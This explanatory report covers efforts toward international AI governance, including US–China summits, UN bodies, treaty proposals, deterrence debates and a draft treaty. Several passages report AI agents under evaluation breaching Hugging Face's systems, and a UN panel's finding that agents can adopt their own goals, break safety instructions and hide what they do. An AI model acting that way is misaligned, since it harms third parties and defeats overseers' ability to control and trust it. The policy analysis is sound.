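# Prospects for an International AI Regime and the Role of US–China Leaders' Summits

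## What would an international AI regime be, and what exists today?

An international regime is a set of shared rules, norms and procedures by which states govern one issue. Regimes exist for civil aviation, nuclear materials and postal services. A regime may have a treaty or an organisation with its own staff, but it needs neither. In artificial intelligence (AI), people disagree about whether states should, or ever will, agree on rules for the most advanced systems, which a few companies build and people in nearly every country use.

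Governments can regulate AI at home, and several do. Supporters of international rules argue that the worst harms they fear, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control, would spread beyond the country where a company built the model. They add that a country that slows down its own companies may lose the lead to a rival. Any common rules would need the United States and China above all others, so people who work on AI policy watched the three meetings that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two may meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

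### What the rules would apply to

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Models that qualified in 2023 no longer do, so a rule that named particular models would be out of date within months.

Lawmakers have therefore looked for a measurable quantity to regulate, usually compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 300 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. Compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts.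 But it doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and better training methods keep getting more out of the same compute.

An evaluation is a structured test, often run before release, of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it stops when told to. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' "weights", the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or modify the models. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so rules that work by supervising the company behind it then lose most of their effect.

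### Four forms a regime could take

The most demanding form is a binding agreement, which creates legal obligations between states. A government first signs to signal that it intends to join, but the treaty's duties bind it only once it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. Those duties apply to the state, which must write them into domestic law before they bind companies such as OpenAI or Alibaba.

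A central agency is a standing organisation with a mandate and a staff. People often call for "an IAEA for AI" or "an IPCC for AI", but these are very different requests. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarises the science and leaves policy to governments. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function. One model covers bodies that enforce standards or restrictions. The other six cover building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating national policies, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits or access. Someone who supports "an international AI agency" may have any of the seven in mind, and a government could join a research body while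 refusing inspections.

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions, each with its own members and its own part of the issue, with no single body in charge. Supporters want existing bodies, such as the UN agencies for telecommunications, shipping and aviation, to extend their mandates to cover AI. This is easier to start because it requires no new institution, but it leaves many bodies working on the same issue. Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe, in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), described a "mosaic" of national policies, declarations and voluntary commitments, and worried that the many bodies would duplicate one another's work or compete for attention.

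Voluntary norms, such as declarations, codes of conduct and company pledges, are the loosest form. No court enforces them, but *International AI Institutions* notes that they can catch on while formal negotiations are stuck. The same review observes that American policy was shifting from treaties towards nonbinding international agreements well before the current administration's fights over AI.

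A regime can easily combine these forms. Nuclear non-proliferation, for example, has a treaty, an agency and informal clubs of exporting states. A single state can also govern AI across borders by making rules on its own that companies elsewhere cannot avoid, but this is not a regime because the rules are not shared. American limits on chip exports work this way, and so does the "Brussels effect", in which foreign firms adopt EU rules to keep selling in the EU.

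### Why two countries weigh so heavily

American companies, led by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make the most capable models. Chinese companies trail them by some months and publish the strongest open-weight models. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that American companies also dominate further down the supply chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the cloud data centres, and Nvidia supplies the chips. The one large exception is the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which manufactures the chips.

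Spending gives a rough idea of how far the United States and China are ahead of other countries. Chatham House judges that the United States outspends China and that the two together outspend the rest of the world. It cites industry estimates that the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, will have capital spending of $527 billion worldwide in 2026. Its separate figures for the two countries are older. Private AI investment in the United States was $110 billion, and Chinese AI investment was on course for $98 billion in 2025. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the American one covers only private money and the Chinese one isn't limited in that way. Britain gave its public testing body, one of the better-funded ones, £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than a major private lab spends in a week.

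A treaty on frontier models between the United States and China alone would cover almost all frontier development, at least for now, while a treaty among all other countries would cover many users but hardly any developers. Most other governments also have reasons not to push for a regime. Many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology, and Chatham House reports that they tend to put access to it ahead of regulating it. In the United States, private companies make the important decisions about what to train and when to release it, so the government could promise restraint to other countries only if it were prepared to impose it on those companies.

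### The one treaty: the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, which do not include China. They are fifteen of the Council's member states, the EU, and five non-member countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

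The convention is not yet in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but no one else has so far. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It will take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the fifth ratification. If that ratification came in late December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

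Once the convention applies, each party must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For the rest of the private sector, a party can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, and the EU intends to do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Parties must also maintain a system for identifying and reducing risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". They must set up independent domestic oversight and consider whether some uses should be banned, and they must report on all this within two years of joining.

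For frontier models, though, the exemptions in Article 3 matter more than the duties. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run in a company's data centre is a clear case of such research. The convention sets no threshold of compute or capability, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter. Its drafters were thinking about uses such as a welfare office cutting someone's benefits with an algorithm, which is a different subject from frontier models.

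Csernatoni welcomed the convention as one of the first times the United States and the EU had formally aligned on AI rules, but described it as a set of minimum standards without a strong mechanism for reporting or enforcement. She is right about enforcement, since parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any of them can leave with a little over three months' notice. She is slightly harsh on reporting, because the convention does require parties to report, although they will decide the format later.

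China cannot sign the convention either, because only the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the text may do so, and China did not help draft it. China could join only after the convention is in force, and only if invited, which requires the consent of every party.

### The UN's panel and its annual Dialogue

The UN has created bodies for the two mildest of the seven institutional models, scientific consensus and political discussion. The General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established both bodies and limited them to non-military AI. Member states adopted it by consensus in August 2025.

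The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They synthesise existing research in an annual report, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and write shorter briefs when they see a need. The earlier consensus did not extend to the appointments, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Two of the 40 were still American nominations, according to the IISD, a sustainable development institute that follows UN negotiations.

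The panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office, and a full report is due in 2027. According to the United Nations (2026) summary, the main problem it raises is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. *International AI Institutions*, which predates the panel, lists several objections to the idea. One is that the climate panel could build on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, whereas AI researchers still disagree about basic risks and often cannot get access to companies' data.

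An incident last summer shows the limits of the panel's role. During an evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident in September. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the members saw neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. They drew a more serious lesson about current training methods, which can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But the panel's mandate is to analyse research, so it cannot demand records from OpenAI or tell the company or the US government what to do.

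Governments discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members and meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its outcome was a summary by the two chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four points of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise but also has wide-ranging implications, the divide between rich and poor countries persists, human rights and children need protection, and no one can govern AI alone. Governments presumably converged on these points because it is hard to imagine any of them objecting.

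The second session may be a little more substantial. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, it will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The resolution instructs the chairs to hold talks between governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will feed into a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 declaration on technology, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. In that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

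### The summits

The other continuing series of summits began outside the UN. In November 2023 the British government invited ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm. The series' most specific promise about frontier models came from companies rather than states. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish their own protocols for managing severe risks. As Csernatoni pointed out, neither summit came near a binding agreement to pause high-risk development.

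She also expected the third summit, in Paris, to turn from safety towards economic growth, and it did. The summit ended in February 2025 with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that China signed but the United States did not. The official titles reflect this shift, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and China again endorsed the same declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that the text appeared a day late with the support of 88 countries and organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum, in *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), put the total at 89 countries and the EU, and the Indian information portal Vikaspedia gives 91 countries and organisations. The declaration drew broad support, but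 it contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capacity across countries, as Daily Sabah noted in *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Its text is about spreading the benefits of AI, under seven headings that the hosts called chakras.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the UN Dialogue and said the participation of developing countries would be one of his government's main themes, La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wants AI governance to become "operational", but he did not specify what the summit would adopt.

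### No limit that binds both

No international instrument in force limits the development of frontier models in either the United States or China. The only AI treaty has one ratification. China has not signed it, and it does not cover most research done before a model's release, so neither its entry into force nor US ratification would change this.

Some international lawyers point out that existing law already applies to AI, because human rights law, the laws of war and the rules on state responsibility cover whatever technology a state uses. But those rules concern what states do with a system and the harm that follows, and they do not limit what a company may train. The EU's AI Act does impose duties on American and Chinese developers of the largest models, but only if they place those models on the European market. A developer that finds the duties too heavy can stay out of Europe and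 continue training at home.

The United States and China have accepted some common texts on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and let the 2025 UN resolution pass without a vote. None of the three would require either government to stop, delay or even disclose a training run.

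## Why do many analysts think a binding regime is unlikely?

Most analysts who expect no binding agreement on frontier AI still think one could be useful. Chatham House accepts that the risks cross borders but judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for the United States and China at present. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht considers it "nearly impossible" to agree on meaningful rules before the dangerous systems exist. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* on the legal site Lawfare, expect a treaty to fail and also think signing it would leave the United States worse off.

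These analysts' arguments overlap considerably, and some are much stronger than others. The simplest evidence for their view is that the United States, which has the best models, keeps rejecting a binding regime.

### What the American government has refused

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry (GZERO Media, 2025). He also said that the United States led the world in AI and that his administration planned to keep that lead (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*). He refused to sign the summit's closing statement (Deseret News, 2025).

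On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the same message to the UN Security Council. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the message at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, adding that AI could not thrive under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

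Trump himself spoke against AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, though reports differ on what kind he opposed. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) have "globalist regulation", and Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) agrees in substance. "Robust" would rule out strict rules of any origin, while "globalist" would rule out only those from abroad. "Globalist" is the safer reading because three of the four reports support it and it fits what Kratsios had been saying. ABC News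 notes that Trump has also repeatedly said existing American law goes far enough. But he told the other leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful managing.

The US record is a little less absolute than "totally" suggests. Kratsios and Trump were attacking control by international bodies, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would not involve one. The Trump administration has also tolerated texts that impose no obligations. It let the UN resolution on the scientific panel pass a month before Kratsios's speech, and it endorsed the New Delhi declaration within days of his remarks there. The policy is also specific to one administration, since the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, as McBride and Thierer point out with disapproval.

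The White House also does not object to other countries following common rules, provided the rules are American. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a July 2025 executive order whose stated aim is worldwide adoption of American AI technology, standards and "governance models".

### Why would the leader bind itself?

Leicht and Chatham House both explain this record by incentives. If Americans wanted to restrain their own developers, Congress or the states could already do so without any other country's agreement. A treaty would therefore give Washington nothing on AI that it cannot get alone, and Washington would have to give up some of its freedom of action. Leicht adds that what Washington does want from other countries, such as manufacturing, military bases, intelligence and help with export controls, has little to do with AI safety. He also doubts that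 it would now make even small concessions to allies in exchange for their support, as it did during the Cold War.

This argument is strong only for harms that start in America. Congress cannot regulate a training run in Hangzhou or stop people from downloading an open-weight model that a Chinese company has published. If such a model helps someone attack an American hospital's network, only the Chinese government could have prevented its release. Axios (2025) also pointed out after Kratsios's UN speech that if an AI disaster happens, the United States may be outside whatever agreement other countries have for dealing with it.

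Washington worries about foreign AI, but so far it has preferred to withhold chips. A few days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, through which Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips remotely. Such a rule requires neither China's agreement nor inspections of American laboratories. The incentive argument is therefore that the leading country sees no reason to accept limits in exchange for its rival's restraint while it believes it can slow the rival without accepting any. This argument would weaken if export controls stopped working, or if Americans came to fear their own models as much as China's.

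### What would China accept?

Unlike Trump, China's leaders have called for global AI rules. Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the 2025 APEC summit, The Tribune reported. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which relied on Chinese official accounts, reports that he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and that in Shenzhen he urged China and the United States to coordinate to keep AI under human control.

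Beijing risks little by making these proposals. A government can safely support global rules when it knows that its main rival will refuse them, and doing so makes it look responsible to the many countries that want a say. China's response to texts that might constrain it is a better test of its commitment. McBride and Thierer mention that it declined to endorse even a nonbinding blueprint from an international conference on military AI. Chatham House reports that China "cannot accept" verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes.

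Chatham House attributes that objection to China alone, which seems unfair. Leicht rightly applies it to both powers, since it is hard to imagine OpenAI opening its weights to Chinese inspectors. He thinks even milder disclosures, such as a model's size or training compute, could reveal things a government would rather keep secret. The objection depends partly on the technical question of whether inspectors would need the weights at all.

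China's lag behind the United States probably matters as much as its secrecy. A cap at today's level of capability would make that lag of some months permanent, so Beijing would have little reason to sign. A cap well above today's level would suit it better, because Chinese companies could catch up while American ones were held at the limit, but members of Congress would object for that reason. China would presumably also want concessions on American chip export controls, which Castillo and Kurtenbach call a "perennial sore point". This is inference from China's interests, not stated policy. It suggests that Beijing would readily join an organisation for sharing technology and setting standards, might discuss equal limits in exchange for chips, and would refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

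Leicht thinks China could not build a regime without the United States, because countries that joined a Chinese-led project would risk losing access to American chips and models, and few middle powers would take that risk.

### Relative gains, distrust and a small game

A government can reject an agreement that would benefit both sides because the other side would benefit more. International relations scholars call this the problem of relative gains. It is especially serious in AI because many officials believe one country can win the race. Chatham House describes the prize as a system that would give its owner an advantage no rival could match. On that view, a year's pause is tolerable if both sides observe it but could be ruinous for a country that paused alone.

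Distrust is a second obstacle, because each side fears that the other will sign an agreement and then cheat. McBride and Thierer argue that states break their legal commitments when their security is at stake, and that illiberal states will never feel bound by them. Distrust did not ease in November 2026, when, Business Standard reported, an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, emboldened members of Congress who want stricter export controls on China. Even supporters of a regime take the problem seriously. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who favours international "red lines" for AI, told the Security Council that agreements must be verifiable "because countries may not trust each other", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

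A simple game illustrates these worries and how much the outcome depends on one number. Sides A and B each choose whether to restrain their frontier development or race. The payoffs are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 4p if it restrains and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it races, so restraint is better only when p is greater than 2/3. Although both sides like mutual restraint best, a side that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain will still race. A treaty could do a lot of good here even with weak enforcement, because neither side gains by cheating on a partner that complies, and each only needs to be convinced that the other will comply.

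If winning the race is worth 5 instead of 3, A prefers it to a shared pause. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pausing for every value of p. A would therefore race even if it were certain that B would pause. This change turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises alone have no effect.

Concern about relative gains can turn the first game into the second even if the prize stays the same. Suppose each side subtracts from its own payoff a fraction k of whatever the other side gets. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4k, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 3, since the rival gets nothing. Once k is above 1/4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. An agreement will therefore fail if governments count even slightly more than a quarter of the rival's gain as their own loss.

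The agreement can hold if cheating is likely enough to be detected. In the earlier version with the 5 and without k, a cheater whom the other side catches ends up with 2. If the probability of being caught is d, cheating on a compliant partner is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. This falls to 4, the payoff from mutual restraint, when d is 1/3. Mutual restraint therefore holds if the chance of detection is at least one in three, which is lower than the phrase "verifiable treaty" might suggest.

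Detection can keep an agreement going but doesn't start one, because a side that restrains alone still gets 0 (assuming that catching the cheater does not make up for the time the restrained side lost). By the same comparison as before, A needs p to be above 2/(1 + 3d), which is still 1/2 with perfect detection. False alarms also make an agreement harder to keep. If they end it a quarter of the time even though both sides are complying, restraint is worth 3.5 instead of 4, and d has to reach 1/2 for the agreement to hold.

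In the game, the sides choose only once, whereas real governments watch each other for years and can answer cheating later, which makes cooperation easier. A side caught cheating also loses its advantage, whereas in reality a country that was already far ahead might keep most of it. The game has only two players of equal strength, with no companies, no third countries and no option between full restraint and an all-out race. Most important, it takes the payoffs as given, but much of the disagreement over whether a treaty is possible is about how much the prize is worth. Someone who thinks the winner could not control the system it had built would put the prize below 3, while someone who expects lasting dominance would put it well above 5.

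### Governments that depend on the companies

Chatham House doubts that the two presidents could deliver what they promised, even if both were willing, because private companies hold the knowledge. Developers have commercial reasons to resist disclosure, capability limits and inspections. Regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to examine a frontier model, and often the legal power to demand access, so they rely on what developers choose to tell or show them. McBride and Thierer note that companies refused early on to give the first AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, access to models before release.

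Regulators also have far less money than AI companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, according to Chatham House, while OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could require $100 billion. Technology companies spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. France and Germany, hoping to keep Europe competitive, successfully pushed to weaken the Act's requirements for the most general models.

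These figures are weaker evidence against a binding regime than they seem. A regulator can supervise companies richer than itself, as tax offices already do. Inspecting a model costs far less than training it, and parliaments can grant the legal power to demand access. The November chip rule also shows that Washington will restrict its own companies' customers when it sees a security reason. Concentration could even help a future regime, since a handful of developers is easier to supervise than thousands. Governments' dependence on companies is a good reason to expect a regime to start slowly and be badly staffed, but not to think that it could never start.

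### AI changes faster than treaties

Leicht's most original argument is that governments' views of AI will change during the years it takes to negotiate an agreement. They will discover, probably several times, that AI matters more than they thought or in a different way, and each time they will reopen compromises they have already made. By the time a text is ready to sign, it may no longer suit any of them.

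Leicht cites the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer-market legislation handled by ministry advisers. Once AI became prominent, the Act became a matter of economic policy and, to a lesser extent, security, so ministers and heads of government took over. They had little reason to respect bargains the advisers had struck over other priorities, and the Act nearly failed. Leicht thinks an international negotiation would be worse, because nobody can tell in advance whether to send experts on labour, trade or weapons.

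The Council of Europe's convention supports his point about speed. It requires very little of frontier developers, yet it will take effect no sooner than 31 months after it opened for signature, and drafting it took years before that.

But the AI Act did pass. Its negotiators added rules for general-purpose models late in the process because AI had changed during the talks. Leicht presents the episode as a warning, but it also shows that lawmakers can adapt a text under pressure. The EU had advantages that a US–China negotiation would lack, including a parliament and a habit of majority voting. Still, the timing argument is stronger against long, detailed treaties that fix technical terms for decades than against a short agreement whose parties can update the numbers without ratifying it again.

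### Disagreement about the risks

States have to agree at least roughly on what is wrong with something before they can limit it together. In a UN Security Council debate on AI, Kratsios called existential risk, the idea that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity, an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. Bengio warned the Council that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, protection against AI-made disinformation in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records that Council members also differed on whether governance should be central or national.

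McBride and Thierer ask what would count as "safe" or "aligned" AI and who would decide. They cite research that found no agreement on this even within single countries, and they worry that a global standard could limit what Americans may lawfully say or read. Chatham House is more concerned about evidence, because companies run most of the tests of model behaviour themselves and trust in scientific institutions has fallen. If governments cannot agree on what counts as evidence, they will not agree on who has broken a rule.

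Disagreement over what terms mean is a serious obstacle to treaties on values, such as the Council of Europe's, but much less of one to a limit on training compute, because two governments can measure FLOP without sharing a philosophy. They also don't need to agree on every risk. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist group to get help with a pathogen, and either could support a narrow rule against such help while dismissing the other's remaining concerns.

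Leicht's version is the most dated. He argued that foreign ministries barely understood AI, citing their muted response to the "diffusion framework", an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. If they had understood the stakes, he wrote, they would have fought over their tier. That claim is hard to defend at the end of 2026, now that AI has been on the agenda of three meetings between the American and Chinese presidents and most governments have sent delegations to the UN Dialogue. Governments now give AI more attention but don't agree much on priorities, so this part of his argument still applies in a changed form. He and Chatham House both think a crisis could produce the agreement that discussion has not.

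### Is a treaty needed at all?

McBride and Thierer would not regret the failure of a treaty, because they think American leadership is a better route to safety. In their view, a free country should stay ahead, spread its technology and values, and use AI to strengthen its defences. They do not object to governments discussing safety, but they think binding limits would only let rivals catch up. They also cite research suggesting that fears about AI's effect on democracy are overblown and that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

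Neither finding covers AI systems that act against their operators' instructions, and a lead over China does not protect a country from its own models. That risk is harder to set aside after agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems last summer. There is also a tension in the essay, which argues that monitoring will fail because the cost of training powerful models is changing rapidly and more countries and companies will be able to afford it. If so, American leadership will not keep such models from dangerous actors either.

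Another way to do without a treaty relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers already deter one another from an all-out bid for AI far beyond human ability. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built such a system alone might dominate everyone else or lose control of it, and its rivals could accept neither outcome. Its rivals can interfere because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the buildings as a last resort. In their account, each state holds back because it expects this response.

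In the game, sabotage has the same effect as detection. It lowers the expected value of winning from 5 towards 2, and it doesn't require a treaty. This also explains why a state might show restraint while its leaders denounce every proposed treaty.

Critics doubt that the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is credible. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr for the research organisation RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, possibly on the soil of a nuclear power, over something its rival has not finished building. A president might reasonably hesitate to do this, and a rival who expected hesitation would keep building.

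In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) focused on whether states would know when to act. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better training method, and a government that guesses wrong will either attack without cause or wait too long. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis (2025) was more sympathetic to deterrence but thought that the proposed trigger for action, AI that improves itself with little human help, would come too late for rivals to respond. He wanted earlier and clearer red lines.

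Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang addressed some of these problems. They recommended that states spell out their steps of escalation in advance, build data centres away from cities and make their projects more transparent to one another. These suggestions are sensible, but they require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Rivals would have to agree on where the line is and give each other a way to see who has crossed it, while each was preparing to sabotage the other.

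## What would a binding agreement contain, and do past treaties suggest it could be reached?

Supporters of a treaty want governments to agree in writing on where the line is and who checks that it is kept, instead of leaving both to threats. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders think that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen proposed articles, with commentary on each.

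### Why supporters want one

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and note that governments refuse far smaller risks from nuclear plants. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are informed guesses, but the argument for an agreement would still hold if the chance were 1%.

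No company or country can remove the risk by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want every country in the treaty. They expect the United States and China to bring in most of the others by offering access to chips and security benefits and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

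They also want to stop early. Once AI can do much of AI research itself, governments will have to police how people use existing models as well as which new ones companies train, and that is much harder. People who doubt the extinction argument might still support a halt because they worry about mass unemployment or biological weapons.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that MIRI's leaders, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but give much less support for their claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent it and that governments must enact one now. Scher and colleagues argue both points more fully. They consider a shorter pause, better defences and using AI to solve the safety problem, and object that each might fail. That is a good reason not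 to rely on these alternatives, but they admit that their own plan might fail too.

### The draft treaty, clause by clause

Article I forbids parties from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory develop it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

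The main limit is on training compute. Developers may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 they must hand over their code, data and compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Training runs above 10^24 are illegal, and so is using more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that the EU sets as its threshold for systemic risk. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that limit in a little over a day. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. Companies could keep running those models but could not train successors on the same scale, so the ban is closer to a rollback than a freeze. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to allow for improvements in training methods.

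To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s running efficiently need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster could do small runs but would struggle to complete a forbidden one. Officials would also track new chips from the time they leave the factory, and parties would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

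The draft also bans some research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP will match today's run of 10^24 FLOP in about 4.2 years. A treaty that limited only compute would by then let developers build today's forbidden models without telling anyone.

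The research ban covers more efficient ways of training general models, better AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Medical AI and other specialised work would stay legal. The line between specialised and general research is hard to draw because a technique that improves a medical model may also improve a general one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how to monitor such a ban, does not settle where that line falls. American courts might also object to the ban. Scher and colleagues compare the ban to the secrecy rules for nuclear research, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether those rules violate free speech.

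A party that suspects cheating can request a "challenge inspection". The inspected country must open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors can make up to 20 such visits a year to any one country. But an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus. As worded, this would let either country veto inspections on its own territory. Each would then depend on its own intelligence services, which, under the draft, the other side may not obstruct.

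If a violation continues, parties would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Article XII allows them to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. This is roughly the threat behind MAIM, except that the attacker must publish its target and its conditions for stopping, and may not seize territory or overthrow the government.

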